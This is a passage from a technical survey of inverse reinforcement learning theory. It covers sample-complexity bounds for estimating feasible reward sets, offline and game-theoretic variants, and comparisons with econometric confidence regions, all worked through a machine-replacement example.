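She stops when C_h(n) is at most ε for every period h, and returns the feasible set for the estimated probabilities. The formula for C_h(n) used here is from the proof. The formula in the main text has an extra factor of 2 under the root, which would make her stop later.

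The stopping rule follows from the continuity result. The distance between the sets is at most 2ρ, so controlling the error ‖p − p̂‖₁ everywhere is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the estimated and true probabilities stays below b(n)/n for all combinations and all n at once. Pinsker's inequality bounds ‖p − p̂‖₁ by the square root of twice this divergence. Combining these bounds gives C_h(n).

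Setting C_1(n) equal to ε gives n = 8H²b(n)/ε². The first term of b(n) accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample in any of the SAH combinations, and the second accounts for the S − 1 free probabilities in each combination. Multiplying n by SAH gives a total of order H³SA (log(1/δ) + S)/ε², which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. Metelli and colleagues note that a simpler bound on ‖p − p̂‖₁ would have produced the product S log(1/δ) instead of the sum log(1/δ) + S.

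For the two-period machine with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires about 54,000 queries of each of the eight combinations, or 435,000 in total. The wear rate then has a standard error of about 0.002, and an error of this size would move the set by less than 0.02. The analyst could have stopped much earlier, but the rule depends only on the number of queries, not on their outcomes. It requires as many queries for a transition that always has the same outcome, such as replacement, as for an uncertain one.

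Matching the lower bound means only that the number of queries grows at the same rate. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 150 periods, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the constants in the lower bound give about 3 billion queries. The stopping rule gives about 2 × 10¹⁵, more than 700,000 times as many. The theory does not show where the best method's query count lies between these two numbers.

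### One reference reward or the worst in the set

The two earlier papers report rates without the extra factor S, but the rates refer to different errors, so this does not mean that their algorithms are more efficient.

| Work | Access to the environment | What must be accurate | Order of the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* | Any state and action, discounted rewards | Optimal action values, for a reference pair of rewards | β²SA/((1 − β)⁴ε²) |
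| *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Episodes of H periods | Performance of the learned policy | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Metelli and colleagues (2023) | Any state, action and period | Every reward in both sets, entry by entry | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |

According to Metelli and colleagues, both earlier analyses fix one reward in the true set and one in the estimated set, and require only that each have a close counterpart in the other set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any reward in either set to its closest counterpart in the other. A guarantee for the Hausdorff distance therefore implies one for any reference pair, but not the other way round.

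The factor S arises because the estimates must be accurate for every reward in the set at once. Suppose an action leads to S = 100 equally likely states, and the analyst observes it 10,000 times. For a fixed reward, V is also fixed. If V is 1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half, the typical error in its estimated average is 0.008. Across the whole set, however, some reward has a V that is 1 wherever the analyst overestimated the probability and −1 wherever she underestimated it. The error for that reward is ‖p − p̂‖₁, which is typically 0.079. This is about ten times as large, so reducing it to 0.008 would take about 100 times as many observations, which is a factor of S.

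The tables of rates also mix errors in rewards with errors in performance. To ensure that a learned policy loses at most ε, an analyst who starts from the Hausdorff guarantee needs rewards accurate to ε/(2H). This multiplies the sample size by 4H² and gives a rate of H⁵SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε². The power of H is then the same as in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the remaining difference is the factor S.

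The two papers differ slightly on what the earlier result covers. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states its criterion "for each" reward in both sets, which reads like a worst-case guarantee, while Metelli and colleagues describe it as a comparison with a reference pair. The 2022 paper's confidence interval for the reward grows only with the logarithm of S. This interval is wide enough for a reward fixed in advance, but the calculation above suggests that it is too narrow to cover every reward at once.

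### Exploring without a simulator

An analyst can rarely put the environment in any state she chooses and test an action there. She usually has to start where the environment starts and take actions to reach the states she wants to learn about. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes AceIRL, an algorithm for this situation.

AceIRL keeps an upper limit C_h(s,a) on the reward error for every combination, which shrinks as observations accumulate. It then adds these limits up along possible paths:

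E_h(s,a) = min{ (H − h)R_max, C_h(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) max E_{h+1}(s′,a′) },

where R_max is the largest possible reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. E is large for an action that leads to poorly known parts of the environment, so a greedy version of AceIRL simply explores wherever E is largest, as if uncertainty were a reward. It stops when four times the largest E in the starting state is at most ε. States that are almost impossible to reach contribute little to E, and the analyst can leave them poorly estimated. For the same reason, Metelli and colleagues say that a guarantee for every single reward is out of reach in this setting, and suggest measuring the average error along the worst policy's path instead.

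The greedy version needs on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, the same as uniform sampling with a generative model under the same criterion. The full version differs by choosing the exploration policy that should reduce uncertainty most by the next update, and by ignoring policies that are clearly not optimal under the current estimates. It must solve a convex optimisation problem before each round of exploration, but may need fewer samples when the best action is clearly better than the others.

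In simulations, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi counted the samples needed to find a policy with less than 40% of the largest possible regret. One environment consists of four chains of states with a reward at the end of one of them. With updates every 50 episodes, the full algorithm needed 10,780 samples on average over 50 runs, compared with 17,840 for random exploration and 24,180 for the greedy version. With updates only every 200 episodes, the full algorithm needed 16,160, only slightly fewer than random exploration. Uniform sampling with a generative model needed 1,900, so having to travel to the informative states added many samples. In three smaller environments the exploration methods differed little. All these figures describe the policy learned from one recovered reward and do not measure how close the estimated set was to the true one.

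Large state spaces are a problem for all these methods because S appears in every rate. A common remedy is to assume a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, estimating the feasible set takes a number of expert samples proportional to S. This holds even when the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the analyst can ask about any state. If the analyst already knows the expert's policy, about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes suffice, whatever the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues therefore classify candidate rewards by how nearly optimal they make the expert, instead of estimating the feasible set. In the linear case, their algorithm for this task needs a number of samples that does not depend on S. Without the linear structure, they prove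 that the task requires at least on the order of H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² episodes.

### Payoff sets in games

The same approach works when the observed behaviour comes from two players responding to each other. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) consider a game in which each player has n actions and a matrix of losses between −1 and 1. The players repeat a fixed pair of mixed strategies that form a Nash equilibrium, so neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The analyst sees only their actions, estimates how often each player takes each one, and returns all loss matrices for which these frequencies would be an equilibrium.

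If the equilibrium is exact, an observer may never be able to estimate the set. Suppose one player always chooses the first column and the other always chooses the second row. The row player's choices fit any losses for which, in the first column, the second row's loss is no greater than the first's. If the row player instead chooses the first row even once in a million times, the two rows must have exactly equal losses in that column. The feasible sets in these two cases are a distance of 1 apart, but no realistic sample would distinguish the cases.

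Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that every action a player uses has probability at least π_min. The number of observations is then of order

log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

and the simple method above achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of seeing every action that the players use, as with the expert who takes an action once in a hundred times. The second resembles the bracket in the IRL bound. There are no transition probabilities here, but a player's expected loss is an average over the other player's n actions, and some loss matrix in the set lines up with the errors in all n estimated frequencies.

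They also study players who are only approximately in equilibrium, so that each could gain at most α by switching. The sets then no longer jump when a very rare action appears. If the row player chooses the first row with probability π, the inequality only requires that the first row's loss exceed the second's by at most α/π. However, this limit is sensitive to small changes in π when π is comparable to α. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.05, the limit is 2, which every pair of losses satisfies. With π = 0.065, the limit is 1.54, so losses of 1 and −1 no longer satisfy it, and each must change by 0.23 to reach the nearest pair that does. The analyst therefore has to estimate a probability of about α/2 with a small relative error, even though such an action appears in only a few rounds out of a hundred.

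The sample size is therefore of order (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α). Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order and that the simple method achieves it when ε is below about 1/√n. For larger ε, their guarantee has an additional term, √n log(1/δ)/(εα). The rates are the same whether or not the game is zero-sum.

An analyst who believes in exact equilibrium but cannot rule out rare actions could choose a small α and estimate the larger set. This larger set contains every loss matrix that fits exactly, so it is an outer set for the one she wants. Making α ten times smaller brings the two sets closer together but requires about ten times as many observations.

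## What can be learned about the set from recorded demonstrations alone?

Most of the guarantees above assume that the analyst can collect new data where she needs it, from a simulator or by exploring, but often she has only a fixed log. In the earlier example, the owner always keeps a new machine and always replaces a worn one, so the analyst had to know from another source that a worn machine stays worn if kept. Now suppose she doesn't know this.

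### An action nobody took

As before, keeping a new machine has reward 1, replacing either machine has reward −1, the wear rate is 0.5, and the unknown is c, the reward for keeping a worn machine. Let y be the probability that a worn machine is as good as new after a period of further use, perhaps because a fault clears by itself. Keeping a worn machine once is no better than replacing it if

c ≤ 0.241 − 1.241y.

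A reward of c = 0.1 fits the owner's behaviour if y is 0 but not if y is 0.5. Her log looks the same in both cases because she never keeps a worn machine. However long the log is, the analyst cannot tell from it whether 0.1 belongs to the feasible set.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that this happens in general when the data leave some states and actions uncovered. One cause is the usual definition of the feasible set, which requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including those she never reaches. The paper's definition instead requires only that her policy earn as much as possible from where she starts. The analyst then no longer needs to know what the expert would do in states she never reaches, but still needs to know where the actions she rejects would lead.

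Under the softmax model, this problem disappears as the log grows, because every action has a positive probability. The owner sometimes keeps a worn machine, and the log records what happens next. The problem arises mainly with experts who always take the same action in a given state.

### The tightest learnable subset and superset

Lazzati and colleagues assume that the analyst has two logs. One comes from the expert, who takes a single action in each state and period. The other comes from a behavioural policy, which takes the expert's action at least some of the time in every state she reaches and may take other actions too. An analyst with only the expert's log can use it as both.

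An unlimited amount of such data would still be consistent with many transition models, each with its own feasible set. The intersection of these sets contains the rewards that are feasible under all of the models, and their union contains those that are feasible under at least one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the intersection and union are the tightest subset and superset of the true feasible set that anyone could learn from the two logs.

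In the machine example, y can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subset is c ≤ −1 and the superset is c ≤ 0.241. If y is actually 0.1, the feasible set is c ≤ 0.117, which lies between the two.

In econometric terms, y is partially identified, with identified set [0, 1]. The missing transitions play the same role as the missing survey answers in Imbens and Manski's example. The data and assumptions allow every pair (c, y) that satisfies the inequality above, and the values of c in these pairs form the superset. The superset is therefore an outer set for the feasible set that the analyst could calculate if she knew y, but it is the sharp identified set for c given the data she has.

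The subset is an inner bound on the feasible set, so it may not contain the true reward. If the owner's true c is 0 and y is 0, her reward fits her behaviour but lies outside the subset. An analyst who wants to know what the owner values should therefore report the superset. The subset is useful for someone who needs a reward that is certain to make the owner's policy optimal, for example to train a machine to imitate her.

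Assumptions about y narrow the gap between the subset and the superset, as Manski suggests. If an engineer can rule out recovery rates above 10%, the subset grows to c ≤ 0.117 while the superset stays at c ≤ 0.241. More demonstrations from the same owner would not change either set.

With only the expert's log, the subset is very restrictive. The log cannot rule out that an untried action leads to the same next states as the expert's action, so a reward in the subset must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This excludes any explanation in which the expert accepts a loss now for a gain later, as an owner might when replacing a worn machine. Lazzati and colleagues call this result "a bitter lesson" and note that it brings IRL closer to copying the expert. A second log helps if it shows that a rejected action leads to different next states from the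 expert's action. In the machine example, records from a careless operator who sometimes runs worn machines would be enough.

### Pessimism about the estimated transitions

So far the analyst has known the transitions that the logs cover. In practice she estimates them, so a subset computed from the estimates may contain rewards outside the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues' first algorithm uses the estimates directly, and its two sets approach the learnable ones as the logs grow. Their second, PIRLO, also ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the feasible set contains the estimated subset and lies inside the estimated superset, a property they call inclusion monotonicity.

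PIRLO takes its name and approach from pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, which discourages a learner from relying on actions that the data barely cover. It starts with a confidence set of transition models. Where the log has data, each model's transition probabilities must stay within a margin of the observed frequencies, and this margin shrinks as the number of observations grows. Elsewhere the probabilities are unrestricted, except that the expert's actions must not lead to states she was never seen in. PIRLO keeps a reward in the subset only if it fits under every model in the confidence set, and removes it from the superset only if it fits under none.

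If the confidence set allows wear rates from 0.45 to 0.55, the upper limit on c in the superset rises from 0.241 to 0.281. The limit in the subset stays at −1 because, at y = 1, keeping and replacing a worn machine both lead to a new machine, whatever the wear rate.

Checking every model can be computationally hard in larger problems, so PIRLO uses a shortcut. For the subset, it values the expert's action under the model that gives that action the lowest value, and the alternative under the model that gives the alternative the highest value. For the superset, it does the opposite. Because the two models can differ, the subset is smaller and the superset larger than necessary. In the machine example, the shortcut moves the two limits to −1.77 and 0.98, because it can use a wear rate of 0.45 to compute one value and 0.55 to compute the other. The inclusion guarantee still holds, and the analyst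 can check a candidate reward in time of order HS²A log S, where H is the number of periods, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

To bring both estimated sets within ε of the learnable ones, PIRLO needs a behavioural log whose number of trajectories is at most of order

[H³Z + H⁶/ρ_E] log(1/δ) (log(1/δ) + S)/ε² + log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − ρ_b)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and period that the behavioural policy reaches, and ρ_b is the smallest probability with which it reaches any of them. ρ_E is the smallest probability with which it reaches a combination that the expert uses. (The theorem has a slightly smaller number in place of S, the largest number of states reachable in any one period.) The distance between sets is again the Hausdorff distance, but errors in individual rewards count in proportion to how often the behavioural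 policy visits them, and Lazzati and colleagues divide them by the largest reward.

The last term is the amount of data needed to see every reachable combination at least once. A similar term, without ε, is enough for the expert's log, because she always makes the same choice in a given state, so one observation reveals it. The term with H⁶ is the extra data needed to guarantee inclusion, and it can be the largest. With ten periods and ten equally likely combinations in each, it is 100 times the term before it. Lazzati and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so a better method might not need all of this extra data.

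An analyst can use the two estimated sets to sort candidate rewards into those that fit the data, those that do not, and those for which the data are inconclusive. This sorting could be used to check a reward produced by another algorithm, and Lazzati and colleagues try it on highway driving data.

### Matching rewards by their value functions

A second approach estimates the formula by which each value function V and non-negative shortfall A produce one feasible reward, rather than bounding the set. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) treats this formula as a mapping from pairs (V, A) to rewards. A good estimate of the mapping gives nearly the right reward for every pair. This is more demanding than a small Hausdorff distance with the same measure of error, because the Hausdorff distance compares each reward with its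 nearest counterpart, whatever pair produced it.

They measure the error by choosing an evaluation policy and comparing its expected future reward under the true and estimated reward functions. States count in proportion to how often this policy visits them. The result therefore depends on whether the log covers the evaluation policy, and the concentrability coefficient C* measures this. It is an upper limit on

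(1/(HS)) Σ d_eval(s,a)/d_log(s,a),

where the sum runs over all periods, states and actions, and each d is the probability of a state and action in a given period. If the evaluation policy uses some combination half the time and the logged policy uses it a twentieth of the time, the ratio is 10. If the logged policy never uses it, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues make this method pessimistic by subtracting from each estimated reward a penalty that is large where data are scarce, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the true reward for the same V and A. In the earlier two-period example, overestimating the wear rate turned a true reward of 1 into an estimate of 1.2, and a penalty of at least 0.2 would have removed the excess. Without the penalty, a planner could choose an action only because its reward was overestimated. With it, a policy that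 is optimal under the estimated reward loses at most ε under the true one, provided that the evaluation policy is optimal under the true reward and the error for that policy is at most ε.

For all pairs (V, A) at once, on the order of H⁴S²C*/ε² trajectories suffice, plus a smaller term if the expert randomises and the log shows only the action she chose. One factor of S again comes from covering every reward at once. Zhao and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² trajectories, where A now stands for the number of actions. When there are at least as many actions as states, the two rates differ only in the power of H and logarithmic factors.

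If the expert's policy generated the log and is also the evaluation policy, C* can be set to 1 and the bound improves by a factor of H. The error measure then involves only rewards that the expert collects, so the coverage problem remains. In the machine example, the error measure does not depend on c, and the guarantee holds for any y because it leaves out the reward that y makes uncertain.

Lazzati and colleagues object that the resulting rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the log covers her policy well enough. An analyst can always construct a reward that makes her exactly optimal, whatever the missing transitions are, by giving 0 to every action she takes and −1 to all others.

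### Scoring rewards instead of sorting them

A reward just outside the feasible set may describe the owner almost as well as one inside it. In their work on large state spaces, Lazzati and colleagues therefore give every reward r a score,

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn under r, and J_E(r) is what the expert's policy earns. The feasible set consists of the rewards with a score of zero. They call the approach reward compatibility, although a higher score means a less compatible reward.

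Suppose again that the analyst knows y is 0 and that the owner starts with a new machine. A reward of c = 0.25 exceeds its limit by 0.0086. An owner who never replaced the machine would keep a worn one for 8.18 discounted periods on average, so the score is 8.18 × 0.0086 = 0.07. For c = 0.30, the score is 0.48.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* and *Reward Compatibility* show that scores can be much easier to estimate than the set. For example, suppose an owner has 1,000 types of machine and makes one decision about a type drawn at random. Keeping a machine of any type earns θ, which is between −1 and 1, and replacing it earns 0. If she keeps every type, any θ from 0 to 1 fits, but if she replaces just one, only θ = 0 fits. The analyst therefore has to check all 1,000 types to know the set, even though a single number describes the reward. But replacing one type raises the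 score for θ = 1 only from 0 to 0.001, so an analyst who wants the score to within 0.01 can ignore that exception.

Estimating J_E(r) for a given reward is just as simple. The analyst adds up the rewards in each demonstration and averages the totals. With ten periods and rewards between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 3,000 demonstrations are enough to get within 0.5 of the true average with 95% probability, regardless of the number of states. The other part of the score, J*(r), requires knowledge of the environment, which Lazzati and colleagues obtain by exploring. The linear structure described earlier keeps the amount of exploration needed from depending on the number of states.

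### The likeness to a criterion function

Econometricians also score every candidate when they build a confidence region from a criterion function. Under exact optimality, C(r) could serve as the population criterion function, because it is zero on the identified set and positive elsewhere. Both methods keep the candidates that score at or below a threshold, so raising the threshold can only add candidates. If every estimated C(r) is within ε of its true value, a threshold of ε keeps the whole identified set and admits no reward whose true score exceeds 2ε.

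The earlier test of c set its threshold in standard errors, so 500 observations were enough to reject c = 0.30, and more data would rule out values closer to the limit. C(r) is in units of reward, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepts c = 0.30 however long the log is. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that the threshold can allow for noise in the demonstrations or for an expert who is not quite optimal. Noise shrinks with more data, but the expert's mistakes do not, so an analyst who uses one threshold for both should say how much of it is for each.

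Scores in units of reward also depend on scale. Dividing every reward by 100 divides the score by 100, and a reward that is zero everywhere always gets a score of zero, the best possible. A low score is therefore informative only if the analyst has fixed the scale. *Reward Compatibility* restricts rewards to between −1 and 1, which limits how large they can be but still allows very small ones.

The same paper covers experts whose shortfall is known to lie between L and U. The score is then the distance from the observed shortfall to that interval. The sample sizes are of the same order as for an optimal expert.

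### Best and worst scores from a fixed log

Without exploration, J*(r) depends on the missing transitions, so the analyst cannot learn the score either. *Reward Compatibility* replaces it with the lowest and highest scores that are possible given what the log covers. Rewards whose worst score is zero form the learnable subset, and those whose best score is zero form the superset. (The paper prints the inclusions the other way round, but this order follows from its definitions.)

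| Reward for keeping a worn machine | Best score | Worst score, y unknown | Worst score if y is at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.41 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 4.03 | 1.29 |

The first reward fits in every case, and the third does not fit in any. The log alone isn't enough to determine whether the second fits, but the log and the engineer's limit on y together are.

A threshold above zero makes the bitter lesson less strict. With a threshold of 0.5 on the worst score, the analyst keeps values of c up to −0.84, including some under which replacing a worn machine costs more today than keeping it. But the owner's policy may then fall short of optimal by up to 0.5 under the rewards she keeps.

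The method needs a behavioural log of order H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²ρ_b) trajectories to estimate both scores for every reward at once, up to logarithmic factors and again with an additional term for seeing every reachable combination. Unlike PIRLO, it does not require the behavioural policy to cover the expert's actions, because it estimates her earnings directly from her own log. But scores lose the advantage they had in large state spaces. Since ρ_b is the probability of the rarest combination the policy reaches, it is usually tiny when there are many states, and assuming linear rewards and transitions does not help. *Reward Compatibility* leaves open how to define coverage so that an analyst with a fixed log could benefit from this structure.

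## Is a sample-complexity guarantee a confidence region?

Under a PAC guarantee, the estimated feasible set is probably close to the true one. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the estimated set contains the true set, and usually it doesn't contain it. In the earlier test of c, the reward for keeping a worn machine, the estimated limit falls below the true limit in about half of all samples, whatever the sample size. The estimated set then leaves out rewards that belong to the true set. To get a confidence region, the analyst has to enlarge the estimate.

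### Enlarging the estimated set

Suppose the Hausdorff distance between the true feasible set R and its estimate R̂ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. We define the region as every reward function with values between −1 and 1 that differs by at most ε in each entry from some reward function in R̂.

If the two sets are within ε of each other, every reward in R is within ε of some reward in R̂, so the region contains all of R. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ, which makes the region a confidence region with set coverage.

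The argument for coverage uses only one direction of the Hausdorff distance. The other direction limits how far the region extends beyond the true set R. Each reward in the region is within ε of a reward in R̂, which is itself within ε of a reward in R, so every reward in the region is within 2ε of R. Coverage and this limit hold together with probability 1 − δ. Coverage alone does not imply such a limit, and econometric regions rarely come with one at a given sample size. Econometricians usually show instead that the region shrinks towards the identified set as the sample grows.

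In the two-period machine example, the reward that the estimate wrongly excluded was 0.091 from the estimated set, so a region with ε = 0.1 includes it. When the expert's policy is known, the analyst can check whether any candidate reward is in the region by using linear programming to look for a reward that makes the expert optimal under the estimated transitions and differs from the candidate by at most ε in each entry.

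A sample-complexity guarantee can also be converted into a confidence region when the dataset is fixed. Lazzati and colleagues require the estimated subset and superset each to be within ε of the learnable ones, so the analyst can enlarge the superset in the same way. Their measures of distance satisfy only a relaxed triangle inequality, so the bound on how far the enlarged superset extends beyond the learnable one is a larger multiple of ε.

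### How the two kinds of guarantee differ

| | Region from a PAC guarantee | Usual econometric region |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Any finite size | Valid in the limit |
| Problems covered | All transition probabilities, with the expert's policy known | All data distributions that meet stated conditions, or each one separately |
| Coverage | The whole set | Each value in the set, or the whole set |
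| Level | At least 95%, often far more | Close to 95% in the least favourable case |
| Data | The analyst chooses what to query | The analyst takes the sample as given |
| Error | Largest error in any entry of any reward | Often the error in one reward or prediction |

The first row has exceptions on the econometric side. *Finite Sample Inference in Incomplete Models* (2022) constructs regions for the true parameter that are exact in finite samples. An incomplete model allows several outcomes in the same circumstances, such as a game with several equilibria. *Inference in a class of optimization problems* (2019) mentions two simpler methods. Manski used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, for counterfactual choice probabilities. Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani used Hoeffding's inequality for a partially identified average.

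Both methods apply to the machine example. In the test of c, a new machine wore out in 250 of 500 periods, and the normal approximation gave the region c ≤ 0.270. The limit on c falls as the wear rate rises, so a lower confidence limit for the wear rate gives an upper limit for c. The Clopper–Pearson limit for the wear rate is 0.462, which gives c ≤ 0.271. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.445 and c ≤ 0.285. For a single quantity, then, a region with a finite-sample guarantee can be almost as small as the one from the normal approximation.

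The PAC guarantee is stronger than a finite-sample guarantee at one fixed size. Metelli and colleagues bound the errors in the estimated transition probabilities at all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can check the bound after every round and stop at any point. An ordinary 95% interval does not allow this, because if the analyst keeps recomputing it after every observation, it is certain to exclude the true value at some point.

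When the expert's policy is unknown, both literatures have to exclude experts who take some actions extremely rarely. If every action the expert takes has a probability of at least 0.1, and there are two states, two actions and ten periods, Metelli and colleagues' condition for learning which actions she takes requires 175 observations of her in each state and period at δ = 0.05. This is negligible compared with the number of observations needed to estimate the transitions, as the next calculation shows.

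The guarantees also have different data requirements. Metelli and colleagues' rule needs observations of every action in every state, which a fixed log may not contain. Econometric methods use whatever data the log contains, but usually make assumptions about how those data arose. Molinari assumes a random sample for simplicity and notes that this can fail in games with several equilibria, because equilibrium selection may be correlated across markets. The regions in *Finite Sample Inference in Incomplete Models* need no further restriction on that dependence.

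### Five hundred queries

Suppose the machine runs for ten periods, and the analyst knows the owner's policy but has to learn the transitions. There are two states and two actions, so she has 40 combinations of state, action and period to query. With δ = 0.05 and 500 queries of each, the term b(n) in the stopping rule is

b(500) = ln(40/0.05) + ln(e × 501) = 6.68 + 7.22 = 13.90.

The rule as Metelli and colleagues print it in the main text then bounds the distance between the sets by

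2√2 × 10 × √(2 × 13.90/500) = 6.67.

Two rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so this bound is uninformative. Any bound of 1 or more is also uninformative, because the zero reward belongs to every feasible set and is at most 1 away from any allowed reward. Two feasible sets can therefore never be more than 1 apart, and a region with ε = 1 contains every allowed reward. The analyst needs about 28,700 queries of each combination before her region excludes any reward.

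To reach ε = 0.1, she needs 3.65 million queries of each combination, or 146 million in total. The region's actual coverage is then far above the nominal 95%. With that many queries and a wear rate of 0.5, each estimated wear rate has a standard error of 0.00026. The other transitions always have the same outcome, so their estimates contain no error. The region could miss part of the true set only if some estimated wear rate were off by at least 0.013, which is 50 standard errors.

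For comparison, suppose the only unknown reward in the same machine example is c₁, the reward for keeping a worn machine in the first period. Keeping a new machine has reward 1, replacing either machine has reward −1, and keeping a worn one in later periods has reward −1. Let D_h be the value of a new machine minus that of a worn one in period h. Then D₁₀ = 2 and D_h = 2 − 0.5D_{h+1} in earlier periods, which gives D₂ = 1.336. The owner's choice to replace a worn machine in the first period is optimal if c₁ ≤ −1 + D₂ = 0.336.

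With 500 queries per combination, this limit has a standard error of 0.034, so a one-sided 95% region is c₁ ≤ 0.392. The allowance for sampling error is 0.056, compared with the PAC bound of 6.67.

The standard error describes the limit on one reward when the analyst knows all the others, and it relies on a normal approximation at one sample size. The PAC bound has to hold at every sample size and for all 40 entries of every reward in the set, including the reward for which errors in the estimated transitions have the largest effect. The ratio of the two numbers therefore does not measure how wasteful the PAC bound is.

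A distance between whole reward functions also differs from an error in c₁. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the estimated wear rates are exactly right. With the other rewards at their stated values, the enlarged region still allows c₁ up to 0.669, which is 0.333 above the true limit. A reward function with c₁ = 0.669 is in the region because changing several of its entries by 0.1 each makes the owner's behavior optimal. A limit for one reward taken from a region for the whole function can therefore be very conservative. *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (2020) similarly finds that, under a completeness condition, its confidence regions are conservative for one part of the model's structure but not for the whole structure.

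### What would narrow the gap?

Some of the conservatism is easy to remove. In the table, each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | Bound at 500 queries | Queries per combination for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule as printed | 6.67 | 3.65 million |
| Remove the extra factor of 2 under the root | 4.72 | 1.77 million |
| Use 2ρ/(1 + ρ) instead of 2ρ | 1.40 | 1.59 million |
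| Fix the number of queries in advance | 1.26 | 533,000 |
| Use what is known about the machine | 0.47 | 17,000 |
| Use a normal approximation for the wear rates | 0.40 | 11,000 |

The second and third rows involve no trade-off, because Metelli and colleagues' proof needs neither the extra factor nor the simplification to 2ρ. In the fourth row, the analyst applies Hoeffding's inequality to all 40 combinations at one sample size, so she can no longer stop sampling whenever she likes.

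The largest gain comes from the fifth row, which assumes she knows that replacement always produces a new machine and that a worn machine stays worn if kept. Only nine wear rates are then uncertain, since wear in the last period has no consequences. Her knowledge also limits how much an error in a wear rate matters. The owner can always replace her machine and start the next period with a new one, so for every allowed reward the values of a new and a worn machine differ by at most 4, compared with the 20 allowed for by the general rule.

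This problem-dependent bound holds only for machines that work as the analyst assumes. If a replacement sometimes arrives faulty, the guarantee no longer applies. An algorithm would have to learn such structure from data and account for the chance of getting it wrong, and the number of queries it would need would not be known in advance.

Metelli and colleagues leave open what a general problem-dependent bound should look like. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such bounds often use the gap between the best action and the second best, because a large gap makes the best action easy to find. A feasible set has no single gap, because the expert's action may be far better than the alternatives under one reward, while all actions are equally good under the zero reward. Earlier work on problem-dependent bounds for IRL avoided this difficulty by selecting one reward from the set, so the guarantee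 doesn't cover the others.

For large state spaces, Lazzati and colleagues bound the distance between the sets using widths that adapt to how well the collected data cover the features of each state and action. The analyst could use these widths to build a confidence region, but would first have to work out the constants. The final formula contains an unspecified constant, which doesn't affect the growth rate but is needed to compute the region's size.

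### Variances and resampling

When a transition nearly always has the same outcome, a variance-based bound, such as one from Bernstein's inequality, is narrower than the stopping rule's. Metelli and colleagues' proof already contains a bound with this property. At 500 queries, it limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true probabilities to 0.028. If replacement produced a new machine all 500 times, any other outcome then has a probability of at most 2.7%, and the absolute errors in the two probabilities add up to at most 0.055. The proof then applies Pinsker's inequality, which limits this sum only to 0.236, whatever the outcomes were.

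For a wear rate estimated at 0.5, keeping the divergence gives an interval from 0.384 to 0.616, which is barely narrower than the 0.382 to 0.618 from Pinsker's inequality. Variance-based bounds would therefore help most in problems where few transitions are random. With these bounds, the analyst could no longer calculate the sample size before collecting data. She would not get a better rate for the hardest problems, because Metelli and colleagues' lower bound already includes coin-toss transitions, but that lower bound does not apply to this machine, which has too few states and periods.

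Bootstrap calibration makes more use of the data. The analyst resamples the observed transitions many times, recomputes the quantity that determines the size of the region, and takes its 95th percentile. If she does this only for the errors in the wear rates, she should get roughly the last row of the table, where the bound falls from 0.47 to 0.40. But she loses the finite-sample guarantee. For this machine, the tighter bound isn't worth losing the guarantee, because most of the conservatism came from allowing for problems unlike hers.

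She could gain more by resampling the distance between the sets, since the general formula can give a value much larger than the actual distance, as it did for the excluded reward in the two-period example. But computing this distance requires finding the reward in one set that is farthest from its closest match in the other, which is a hard optimisation problem when reward functions have many entries. The distance also involves a maximum over many rewards, so it can have the kinks at which the standard bootstrap fails.

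*Inference in a class of optimization problems* offers a compromise between the two kinds of guarantee. It uses a normal approximation to build a confidence interval, then bounds how far the true coverage can be from the stated coverage at the given sample size. An analyst could use this bound to check whether 500 observations are enough for the approximation. However, the method covers only one function of the parameters at a time, so it would not give her a confidence region for the whole reward function.

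## When does the estimated set jump, become empty or look too precise?

The guarantees so far require that small changes in the estimated probabilities move the feasible set only a little. Metelli and colleagues' continuity theorem ensures this if the analyst knows the expert's policy and restricts only the size of the rewards. If either condition fails, a tiny error can move the estimated set a long way.

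### Actions the expert almost never takes

In the earlier example, the exactly optimal owner gets reward 1 for keeping a new machine and −1 for replacing either machine. If she always replaces worn machines, her reward c for keeping a worn one can be anything up to 0.241. If she keeps a worn machine even one time in a million, she must be indifferent between keeping and replacing it, so the identified set for c shrinks from a half-line to the single point 0.241.

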